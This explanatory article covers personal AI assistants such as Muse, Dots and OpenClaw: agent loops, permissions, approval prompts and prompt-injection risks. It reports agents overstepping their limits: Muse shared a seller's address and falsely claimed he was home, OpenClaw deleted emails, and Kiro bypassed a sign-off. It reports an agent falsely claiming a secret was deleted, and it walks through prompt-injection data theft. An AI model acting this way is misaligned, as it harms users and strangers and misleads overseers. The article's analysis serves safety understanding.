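# Personal AI assistants: safety concerns, responsibility and the rules for releasing them

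## How personal assistants work and who is involved

A personal AI assistant is a software agent that plans and carries out tasks for one person, using that person's own accounts. It can read email, keep a calendar, fill in web forms, buy things and negotiate a bill, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. Such assistants reached the general public in the autumn of 2026 through two products, Muse from Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and Dots from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). Most of the safety questions about them arise because they aren't much use without access that most people would hesitate to give a stranger, and because they can send messages or spend money by mistake.

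### What counts as a personal assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind, defines an assistant as "an artificial agent with a natural language interface" whose purpose is to plan and carry out series of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. The definition predates these products but still fits them well.

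The definition is based on function, so an assistant that sends an email its user would never have wanted is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. The standard is what the user expects, which is stricter than what the user said. If someone asks for cheaper groceries and the assistant cancels the weekly order, it has followed the instruction without meeting the user's expectations. Gabriel and colleagues say an assistant can stay within expectations by following settled norms, which makes its behaviour predictable, and by checking with the user before doing anything the user might not expect. They also distinguish assistants that serve one individual from those shared by a family or small firm, and from customer-service assistants that help anyone who contacts them. Muse and Dots each serve one individual.

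A chatbot only gives answers, but an agent can also act for the user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) illustrates this difference with email. A chatbot helps to draft the wording, while an agent can in theory take in a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it by itself. The newer assistants also start work without being asked. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot (OpenAI's word for a single assistant) notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and files for the refund once the user agrees.

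The line between personal assistants and workplace agents is less clear. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, imagine an agent that works for a project manager on the day engineers find a serious defect in a product. The agent may postpone the internal launch and tell the affected teams, but it may not overrule the engineers or change a promise to a customer, because other people hold that authority. An office already has such limits, and the employer controls the accounts. At home, one person owns and supervises everything, usually while doing something else. But the same product can be used in both settings. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had a dot turn down a radio interview that clashed with another appointment, answer a bookkeeper's questions and help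 fill in an insurance broker's form.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose an airline cancels a Friday evening flight, and the passenger asks the assistant to get them to Denver by noon on Saturday for no more than $150 extra.

A personal assistant is built around a large language model, the same sort of system that drives a chatbot. The model only produces output, mostly text, and the agent software around it does everything else. The software gives the model text containing the user's request, the company's own instructions, some stored facts about the user and a list of available tools. If the model returns a message, the software shows it to the user. If the model returns a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something like search a mailbox or click a button, the software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This cycle is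 called the agent loop, which Wu and colleagues divide into perception, planning, decision and execution.

For the cancelled flight, the assistant's first pass produces a rough plan to find the booking, check what the passenger has on Saturday, look for seats and change the ticket. On the second pass, the assistant makes a tool call to the mailbox, which returns the booking reference. The call goes through a connector, a link that lets the assistant read or act in an outside account. A connector may allow only some of the actions the account allows. For example, Muse's users choose whether it can only read their mail or also send it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

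On a third pass, the assistant reads the calendar and finds a lunch at one. Its memory, the information about the user that it keeps for later tasks, includes this passenger's preference for an aisle seat and refusal to change planes in Chicago. If something important is still missing, the assistant should ask. In Gabriel and colleagues' example of a restaurant booking, the assistant first asks about cuisine, place and time.

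The assistant next searches for seats. Muse and Dots each give the assistant its own cloud computer with a browser, so it keeps working when the user's phone is off. According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app where the app can finish the job directly, and it uses the browser where the job needs a public website. Say the search returns a flight that lands at 11.20 and costs $90 more. That result goes into the bundle, and the next pass starts from it. If the seat has gone by the time the assistant reaches the payment page, the plan has to change again.

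The loop is powerful because each result can change the plan, but this also makes it fragile, since an error in one step can carry into later ones. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists problems that made earlier agents fail: tool calls in the wrong format, results that never arrived, and early errors that were never corrected. If a task takes twenty steps, each step has a 98% chance of going right, and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole task succeeds about two-thirds of the time. Newer systems keep files, logs and checking procedures between steps so that they can detect failures and recover.

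### Permissions and approvals

To change the ticket, the assistant has to sign in and pay, which requires the user's consent. The user can give it through an approval prompt for one particular action, such as paying the airline $90, or through a standing permission for a whole class of later actions, such as any rebooking under $150. Meta says Muse asks before sensitive steps like sending an email or making a purchase. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can define what a dot may do without asking, partly through a feature called Custom Rules.

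One form can turn into the other with the user barely noticing. Since 2 December 2026, a dot can log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. It then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, as the security site Xcelcor points out in *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A user who thinks they are only approving a flight change has in practice given the dot access to their airline account for as long as the airline keeps the session open.

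Both companies place further safeguards between the model and the outside world. Muse can use a password without the model seeing it. For payments, Stripe's Link service generates a card number that works only once. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same cloud computer, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel allows it. OpenAI also describes a separate check before a dot acts. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often the checks work.

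Every prompt also costs the user attention. Wu and colleagues try to put a price on that with what they call the Agentic Oversight Index:

$$\text{AOI} = U - \lambda P$$

$U$ is the work's value to the user minus the agent's running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1. $P$ is the burden of oversight, which depends on how often the user has to step in, for how long, and how hard the decisions are. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that burden counts. For work of the same value, each extra prompt to the user lowers the score. The formula has no term for harm to anyone other than the user, so a developer who tuned an assistant to this score alone would have a reason to remove prompts that mainly protect other people.

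According to the same paper, current products are partway between two stages. In the earlier stage, the user steers each important decision. In the later one, the assistant handles routine decisions and the user steps in at a few checkpoints.

### From OpenClaw to Muse and Dots

Siri and Alexa have been called assistants for more than a decade, but they relied on narrow systems for tasks like recognising which command a person had spoken. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install and configure themselves, came much closer to the present products. It gives a model a lasting workspace with files, a browser and reusable procedures. It remained a tool for enthusiasts. When Muse appeared, *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (Oman Observer, 2026) described OpenClaw as popular among programmers and reported that agents in general had yet to catch on widely. OpenAI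 has since withdrawn its own earlier attempt, ChatGPT agent, which paused for confirmation when it needed to.

Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Some accounts wrongly give the date as 22 September, perhaps because of Meta's annual conference later that month. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg used the conference on 23 September to show Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to the agent without a phone. Zuckerberg also announced an animated avatar for live conversation, and Meta said that Muse would come to its smart glasses.

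Muse is free for most purposes, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Fried (2026) noted in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that Muse topped the app download charts in its first days. Those charts count someone who downloaded it out of curiosity and forgot about it the same as someone who uses it to run a household.

OpenAI announced Dots at its developer conference on 29 September and first offered it to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. That put OpenAI ahead of Meta in Europe. OpenAI has described the reach of Dots by plan and region, so it is hard to compare the size of Dots with that of Meta's product.

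Other companies offer or plan similar assistants. Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Elon Musk's Grok Bot has named bots that remember context between tasks and ask the user for approval. The plan for Cue is to give each agent its own email address, phone, computer and wallet, within limits the user sets. The start-up Instinct offers a personal agent that people reach by text message.

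### The parties

Several people and companies are involved in rebooking the flight. The developer trained the model or built the agent software. The deployer offers the assistant to the public under its own name ("deployer" has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act). The user is the passenger. The airline, mail provider and payment firm are connected services, which means the assistant reads or acts in their systems.

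Connected services do not always cooperate with personal assistants. Stripe extended its purchase protections to what Muse buys through Link. But Amazon blocked Muse from its store and stated in a pop-up message that "unauthorized AI" violates its conditions of use, according to ABC News.

The people involved also include third parties who never chose the assistant but whose data, money or safety its actions affect. For example, Meta's launch announcement suggests that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner party invitations. Muse would then store information about the health or religion of people who may never have heard of it.

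Who fills each role depends on how the assistant reaches the user. In the simplest case, shown by Muse and Dots, one company does nearly everything. Meta trains the model, called Muse Spark, builds the agent, runs the cloud computer and sells the result. Such a company can see and fix failures at every layer, and it can also change any layer. Dots started on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models that need less computing power. A user's dot can therefore run on a different model than it did the month before while keeping the same name and permissions.

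A start-up can instead build the agent software and rent the model from a larger company. The start-up is then both the deployer and the developer of the agent, and the larger company is the developer of the model. The start-up knows which accounts its users have connected and what they have approved, but it did not train the model and may not be able to explain an odd decision. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but may see only fragments of the task. If the passenger ends up with a ticket to the wrong city, finding out why may require records from both firms.

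The third arrangement has no deployer. Someone installs OpenClaw on a home computer, connects it to a model (rented, or downloaded and run on the same machine) and writes a configuration that sets what the agent should value, what it may remember and which tools it may use. That person makes the choices that Meta and OpenAI make for their customers, including whether the agent must ask before it makes a payment. Volunteers may have written much of the software, and no company controls how the agent uses the accounts it can access.

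## Actions the user did not authorise

An assistant can overstep even when everyone involved is honest and no attacker has planted instructions in the content it reads. The actions its settings allow rarely match those the user would approve. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, quotes Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, who compares using an agent to giving someone your keys and a to-do list. A house-sitter asked to water the plants knows not to read the letters on the desk. An assistant has to infer such limits from its instructions, its permissions and what its model learned in training.

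Instructions are often too vague to show whether the user has authorised an action. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has not yet approved a draft and tells the assistant to "see what Dana thinks". That could mean "email Dana the draft now", or the user could be thinking aloud. An assistant that tries to finish tasks will lean towards sending the draft.

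An AI agent with broad permissions can act on a wrong guess that narrower permissions would block. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. A personal assistant working inside its user's own accounts is in a similar position, because a connector that lets it send email usually lets it send any email to anyone.

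Wang and colleagues collected 695 documented incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. In one kind, which they call boundary violation, an agent reaches or acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. This includes cases where users couldn't tell what the agent had access to. All 12 kinds occurred both when the user took part in every step and when the agent led the work, so keeping a person involved does not rule out any of them. The databases depend on public reports, so they can show that a failure happens but not how often. The team's copy of the data, taken in June 2026, also predates Muse and Dots.

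### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. As an experiment, he let Muse handle the selling for a day. According to *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies beforehand.

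A buyer made an offer, and Muse negotiated and accepted what Robb called "a lowball price" in a post quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave it and arranged a pickup. The buyer arrived late at night. Muse then sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming. The buyer waited, and the sale fell through. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb heard about it afterwards from Muse and told it not to agree to any more pickups without checking first.

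If Robb's account and the screenshots he posted are accurate, Muse moved further from its permissions with each message. Approval for automatic replies plainly covers "yes, it's still available". It arguably covers some haggling too, although a seller might expect a say before the price drops far. It is less clear whether it covers giving out the address. Robb had filled in a pickup location, which shows that he expected to give it to somebody at some point, but he would presumably have wanted to agree to the buyer and the time first. On Robb's account, Muse treated having the address and a plausible use for it as enough reason to share it. Arntz sees a wider risk that an agent will take approval for automatic replies as consent to reveal private details or to arrange a meeting in person.

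"Yep, I'm here!" is a different sort of failure because it was false, and permission to reply would not have changed that. Muse had no evidence that Robb was at home. This message also misled the buyer the most. As far as the buyer knew, the account's owner had accepted the offer, given out the address and just confirmed being in, so it was reasonable to wait outside.

David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. He said that Meta had looked into similar reports before and had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Sood points out that those findings don't establish what happened in Robb's case, and that the screenshots don't show whether Muse bypassed a permission check or used a permission it already had. Meta later talked with Robb about what went wrong,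 Sataua reports, and Robb and the buyer made amends.

Singleton and Robb could both be right. Suppose Muse asked whether it could reply automatically, and Robb said yes. As far as its software could check, Muse would then have had permission to send each message, but Robb would still not have agreed to a stranger's visit. This is how a company can review its logs, find every permission in order, and still have an unhappy user. Who should be held responsible is a separate question.

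The problem arose partly because the buyer's requests moved the conversation along. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate platforms for agents that do professional work for a person's outside clients, and it separates what each party may decide. For example, a freelance engineer's client may ask the engineer's agent to change the current piece of work, but may not authorise it to read the engineer's private email, hand over another client's code or permanently rewrite the engineer's rules. When the client and the engineer want different things, the agent should seek clarification, negotiate or ask for a decision.

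The same division applies to selling your own keyboard, even though that isn't professional work for a client. The buyer was entitled to ask for an address and suggest a time, but only Robb was entitled to say yes. Li and colleagues want tests of whether an agent can tell whom it represents and what the other party is entitled to decide, which one would like to know about Muse. DelegateEval offers a useful distinction but no results yet, because they have not built the dataset or tried the framework on any model.

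Robb also had no chance to step in. Wang and colleagues' central finding is that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between the points where they are involved. Whoever sets up the agent chooses those points, so the same model can fail in different ways on the same task. If Muse had drafted each reply for Robb to send, the lowball offer would have been a draft he could reject. Because automatic replies were on, the sale went from the first message to the doorstep without him.

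### Rules that drop out of the context

An assistant can also lose a clear rule during a task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context. When a long task fills the context, the agent software may compact it, replacing the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model carries on without it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described in posts on X how OpenClaw had deleted emails without permission. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger and triggered compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. OpenClaw then began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run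 to the computer that hosted it.

A better model would not necessarily have helped. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, give a general limit on what an assistant can do with what it has seen. Let $S$ be the user's actual situation, including goals and constraints, $H$ the history of everything the assistant has received, and $A$ the action it takes. Then

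$$I(S;A) \le I(S;H),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The assistant's actions can't reflect the user's situation more closely than its history does. If compaction replaces the history with a summary $C$, and the assistant works from the summary alone, the same reasoning gives

$$I(S;A) \le I(S;C) \le I(S;H).$$

Summarising a text can keep or lose information, but it cannot add any. A cleverer model may write better summaries, but once a summary has dropped a rule, even a cleverer model can recover it only by going back to the original text. The inequality sets an upper bound on how much information a summary can keep, but it does not show how often real summaries drop something that matters.

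It is more reliable to enforce important rules in software than to rely on instructions in the conversation. If Yue's connector had allowed OpenClaw to read and label mail but not delete it, the missing sentence would have made no difference. Robb's new instruction about pickups could be lost in the same way unless the software checks it before every message, rather than leaving Muse to remember it.

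### When an assistant should ask

Asking before every action would prevent most of these failures and make the assistant useless. The choice depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, $H$ the harm if the assistant takes it anyway (no longer the history from above), $r$ the chance that asking prevents an unwanted action, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is $pH$. If it asks, the user pays $c$ for certain and still loses $(1-r)pH$ on average, because some unwanted actions slip through. Asking is better when

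$$c + (1-r)pH < pH, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad r \times p \times H > c.$$

Put a prompt at 25 cents, which is half a minute for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, and suppose the user catches nine unwanted actions in ten, so $r = 0.9$. These are the first steps of a sale like Robb's, with invented but reasonable numbers:

| Action | $p$ | $H$ | $r \times p \times H$ | Better choice |
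|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say the keyboard is still available | 0.01 | $5 | $0.045 | Act |
| Accept $20 below the asking price | 0.30 | $20 | $5.40 | Ask |
| Give the home address and agree a late visit | 0.30 | $500 | $135 | Ask |

The assistant should ask before sharing the address even if it is 99.9% sure the seller wants to share it. At $500 of harm, asking is worthwhile as long as $p$, the probability that the seller does not want to share the address, is above roughly 1 in 1,800. At 99.9% certainty, $p$ is 1 in 1,000.

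One weakness of this rule is that the assistant has to estimate $p$ itself. An assistant that has misunderstood its authority will also be confident that the user approves, so it will not ask when asking would help most. With an address in the pickup field and automatic replies switched on, a model could easily put $p$ close to zero. Nobody can easily check whether a model's confidence is accurate to one part in 1,800. For a few actions with large $H$, such as giving out a home address, requiring the assistant to ask every time is safer than letting it estimate $p$.

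$H$ must also include harm to other people. The buyer in Toronto lost an evening, and an assistant that counts only the seller's losses will ask too rarely. The cost $c$ includes delay as well as attention, since a buyer may go elsewhere while the seller sleeps. Sometimes the assistant can avoid the choice by making the action less harmful. Arntz recommends a public meeting place for an agent-managed listing, which reduces $H$ without adding prompts.

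### Prompts that people stop reading

So far $r$ has been fixed, but users probably read the fortieth prompt of the week less carefully than the first. The consumer technology site Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic says a rate like that leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

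The 93% approval rate doesn't show on its own how carefully users check proposed actions. They may have checked every action carefully and wanted 93 of every 100, or they may have wanted only 86 and approved at least half of the unwanted ones. Telling these cases apart would require an independent record of what users wanted. Older research does support Anthropic's interpretation, however. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the intended scrutiny. As a system performs better, its supervisor also becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

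Suppose an assistant sends 40 prompts a week. One concerns something serious, with $p = 0.05$ and $H = \$400$, so its expected harm is $20. The other 39 are trivial, with 5 cents of expected harm each. An attentive user with $r = 0.9$ reduces the expected harm from the serious prompt to $2. If the trivial prompts lower $r$ to 0.2, $16 remains. Dropping the trivial prompts would give up less than $2 of protection. It would save $9.75 worth of the user's attention and, if $r$ recovered to 0.9, prevent another $14 of expected harm on the serious prompt.

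An extra prompt therefore has a hidden cost, because it makes every other prompt a little less effective. If the other prompts guard against a total expected harm of $S$, and adding one more lowers $r$ to $r'$, the extra prompt is worthwhile only when

$$r' \times p \times H > c + (r - r')S.$$

With $S$ at $20 and a drop in $r$ of just 0.02, the bar rises from 25 cents to 65.

As $r$ approaches zero, the rule no longer justifies any prompt, even for the home address, because a prompt nobody reads is worthless. But when the harm is large and the user has stopped reading prompts, the assistant should leave the action undone or not have the power to take it, rather than go ahead without asking.

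### Testing completion and restraint together

Olieslagers and colleagues tried to design tests in which an assistant could not look safe by doing nothing or capable by acting rashly. They work for Wajo, which sells the main product they tested, a personal assistant called Fo, so their method deserves close scrutiny.

The researchers built a simulated world of restaurants, shops, clinics, landlords and friends, with working websites, inboxes and phone lines. A second model played the user and answered the assistant's questions based on an intent the researchers had fixed beforehand. Some tasks contained traps. In one kind, the user seemed to favour contacting someone but did not authorise it. In another, the assistant could reveal a private detail, such as a relative's diagnosis, on a thread that other people read. Each trap had matched controls, which were nearly identical tasks where the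 user did authorise the message or the recipient needed the private detail. An assistant that avoided the traps by refusing everything would fail these controls.

The team ran each task three times and graded both what had changed in the simulated world, including which mailboxes received what, and whether the assistant had asked first. They compared Fo with three ordinary models that had the same tools and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. They also tested Fo with its guardrails off. These are checks that can hold or edit a message before it is sent. The team ran the same tests on OpenClaw with its own tools and instructions.

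| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User replies per trap run | User replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
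| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | not recorded | not recorded |

Fo completed 71% of the errands and avoided violations in 94% of the trap runs. Without its guardrails, Fo still had most of its lead over the plain models. Both had the same tools, so that part of the lead came from what else Wajo adds to the model, such as its instructions. The guardrails increased the share of trap runs without violations by six percentage points and had almost no effect on the completion rate.

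The transcripts show that Fo still decided to send much the same unrequested emails with the guardrails on as without them. For example, it tried to email a landlord whom the user was only complaining about, but the guardrail held the message and the assistant asked the user. So the model's judgement about its own authority had barely improved. This supports using fixed checks rather than relying on a model's own estimate of $p$.

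It also shows that no guardrail applied when a user had handed over a thread and someone on it proposed a meeting. In those cases, Fo committed the user to the meeting as often as it did with the guardrails off. Muse behaved similarly with the keyboard. In most of the messages it changed, the privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as their own travel dates.

Fo also asked more questions than the plain models. On the control tasks, where the answer was always yes, the simulated user replied 0.42 times per run with Fo, against 0.06 to 0.19 with the plain models. Replies are a rough measure of questions, since the simulated user also responded to progress reports. A real person would have to answer those questions week after week and could get bored. The simulated user got 11% of its decisions wrong, but its answers did not get worse with repetition. In the terms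 of the rule above, the test holds $r$ high and steady, so the 94% probably makes any assistant that depends on asking look better than it would with a real user.

The comparison with OpenClaw also needs some care, because OpenClaw lacks some of Fo's tools, such as a list for tracking open tasks, and the paper acknowledges that this explains part of the gap. The plain models are also a weak baseline, since one sentence told them to act for the user and nothing told them when to check. A short paragraph on when to ask might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

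Olieslagers and colleagues read every violation that the graders had flagged and judged that none of Fo's ten was a clear harm, against 15 to 34 clear harms for each plain model. But employees of the company made this judgement, and they had not yet measured how well the automated graders agree with human raters. The businesses were all invented. The trap runs were also built to be dangerous, so the 94% doesn't mean that 6% of ordinary errands go wrong. Fo's least flattering result, which may be the most useful, came from completion errands that contained a hazard, such as a fee that appears midway. Fo reached the goal without a violation in 61% of these runs, compared with 52% for the best plain model.

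The table omits Muse and Dots, the commercial assistants closest to Fo. Wajo could not test them on the same tasks because they run only inside their makers' own services and offer no programmatic access. Wajo plans to release its test world openly, but outsiders will still need the makers' cooperation to test these two assistants.

### What Muse and Dots do about it

Muse's main protection is the approval prompt. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the software first checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and notifies the user only if it finds none.

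That design reduces the number of prompts, which helps to keep $r$ up. It is weak when a policy covers more than the user had in mind. If Robb's approval of automatic replies counted as a policy for Marketplace messages, every message in the keyboard sale matched it, and Muse had no reason to interrupt him. Checking whether Muse may reply does not settle what the reply may contain or promise, or whether it is true. SiliconANGLE also reports that Muse can't override the Sentinel, the separate agent that controls its traffic with the outside world. This protects the user if Muse tries to get around its permissions, but it helps less if the user granted permissions that were too broad.

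OpenAI's Custom Rules give users of Dots more say over which actions need their approval. A seller could allow replies about availability but require approval for those about addresses and meetings. Such rules would have covered most of what went wrong in Toronto, but somebody has to think of them first, and few people would write a rule against claiming to be at home. Most users will probably keep the default settings, so the defaults matter more than the options. A rule also has to remain in effect throughout a long task, which depends on whether the software enforces it or the model only receives it as an instruction.

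Fo's results suggest that OpenAI's separate check runs at the right point, before a dot acts, since Fo's guardrails caught emails that the model was about to send. But if the user's wording was ambiguous, the check may misinterpret it in the same way the model did. OpenAI's description of the check doesn't include figures like those Wajo published, such as how many unwanted actions it stops and how many wanted ones it blocks.

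Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between delegating everything and doing everything by hand. For a Marketplace sale, these could include a minimum price, a public pickup spot by default, and a single prompt when a buyer wants to come to the seller's home, before the buyer learns the address.

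## Attacks through the content an assistant reads

Nobody in the keyboard sale was trying to misuse Muse. But a personal assistant reads spam, product reviews, fake shops and calendar invitations from strangers, and some of the people who write these might try to misuse it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places text in that content so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, and sending an email may be enough.

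### Why a model can follow a stranger's text

On each pass of the agent loop, the model receives all its input as one long text. If the assistant has just opened a stranger's email, that text includes the email, the user's request and the company's instructions, and the model produces its next output from all of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents become more exposed as they draw on more outside data. The forum traces prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

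Databases once had a similar weakness. A website that pasted a visitor's input into a database command could end up running part of the input as a command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input, whatever its wording. A language model has no separate channel for untrusted text. The software can label an email as untrusted, and developers can train the model to give labelled text less weight. But the label is only more text, and the model's learned response to it can fail on wording the training didn't cover.

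An assistant can't ignore every instruction it reads, because the user wants some of them followed, such as an airline's email saying to confirm a new seat by six o'clock. The assistant has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that only appears to do so. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people, more than crude commands to override earlier instructions.

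OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains the attack for ordinary users and includes an example involving bank statements. Suppose a user asks the assistant to go through the week's email and list what needs a reply. One message looks like a routine notice but also contains instructions for any assistant that opens it to send the user's bank statements. The software adds this message to the model's text along with the rest of the mail. If the attack works, the model returns a tool call that searches the mailbox for statements. The connector allows the search because the user gave the assistant access to the mailbox for this task. The statements are added to the text, and on the next pass the model returns a second tool call that sends them to the attacker. Both calls are in the correct format and within the assistant's permissions.

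### The three conditions for data theft

That theft depended on three things: access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can write, and a way to send information out. Sophos, a security company, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have prevented the theft, but each also helps make a personal assistant useful.

| What the assistant lacks | What the user gives up | What an attacker can still do |
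|---|---|---|
| Private data | Anything that needs the user's accounts or memory, such as rebooking a flight | Feed the assistant false information |
| Untrusted content | Incoming email, most websites and shared documents | Very little, until someone else's text gets in |
| A way to send information out | Replies, bookings and much of web browsing | Mislead the user, or plant false facts in memory |

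A way to send information out is the hardest of the three to recognise. Email is an obvious one, but a web address can also carry information, because the website receives the full address when a browser opens it. An assistant that can only look things up may therefore still be able to leak information. OpenAI has added protection against leaks through links, which it describes as one step in a continuing effort.

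Memory makes the conditions harder to keep apart because they don't have to occur in the same task. An assistant may read a hostile page on Monday, save a false claim from it, and act on that claim on Thursday while it has access to the user's mailbox.

An attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that acts to make an assistant delete files or buy the wrong thing, because no private data has to leave. Meta's Agents Rule of Two covers these attacks because one of its three properties is the ability to either change things or send information out. Under this guideline, an agent may have two of the properties without supervision, but a person must supervise it if it has all three. Muse and Dots normally have all three, so by Meta's own guideline their safety depends heavily on prompts that users may stop reading (see the previous section).

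### Malicious add-ons

An attacker can also get in through software that the user installs on purpose. OpenClaw users can download skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular job. In early 2026, security researchers at Cisco found that a highly ranked skill directed the agent to send data to an outside server without the user's knowledge.

An agent reads a skill as guidance that the user chose. Training a model to be wary of strangers' emails therefore does little against a malicious skill, because the user asked the agent to follow it. A skill's ranking doesn't protect users either, because it measures popularity, which can be faked, and most people who download a skill don't read its instructions.

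Muse depends less on strangers for this. Sheasha writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta built the initial connectors with the services concerned and wrote the instructions for using them. However, Muse can also write its own connectors for other services. If a company reviews every add-on, its assistant can use only those the company has had time to check. An open repository offers far more add-ons but leaves users to check them.

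### "Agents of Chaos"

In early 2026, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) recorded what happened when people tried to break a group of working agents. The study used six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own cloud computer, with lasting memory, email and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, who controlled its settings. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and were encouraged to use impersonation, emotional pressure and hidden instructions.

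The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. They ran commands, moved files and handed over email. In one exchange, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash complained of a privacy breach, said that time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. These requests used no hidden text or technical tricks. Ash met all three conditions because it had access to the mailbox, read a stranger's messages and could reply.

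Another agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and bank and medical details. A rule against revealing sensitive numbers is weak if it only applies when someone asks for the number specifically.

Agents can also prompt each other to act. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question, though the researcher owned neither agent. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments used to measure model use. That is about the length of a short novel and would cost very little, so the lack of a stopping point matters more than the waste. During the exchange, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check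 for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The later section on dividing responsibility covers who should answer for a loop that neither owner started.

Some of the agents' reports were also false. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own mail program and claimed the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to set up the mail program again. An owner who relies on an agent's account of an attack may therefore be misinformed.

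Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches, but they were looking for examples and did not try to measure how often attacks succeed. Several attempts failed. For example, the agents identified a malicious broadcast message as a policy violation and refused to help fake an email. The set-up was also unusually permissive, since nothing restricted the agents' tools and the software was at an early stage. Muse and Dots have approval prompts and outside checks that these agents lacked. The study is still useful because it shows how little skill an attack may take when an agent tries to help anyone who writes to it politely.

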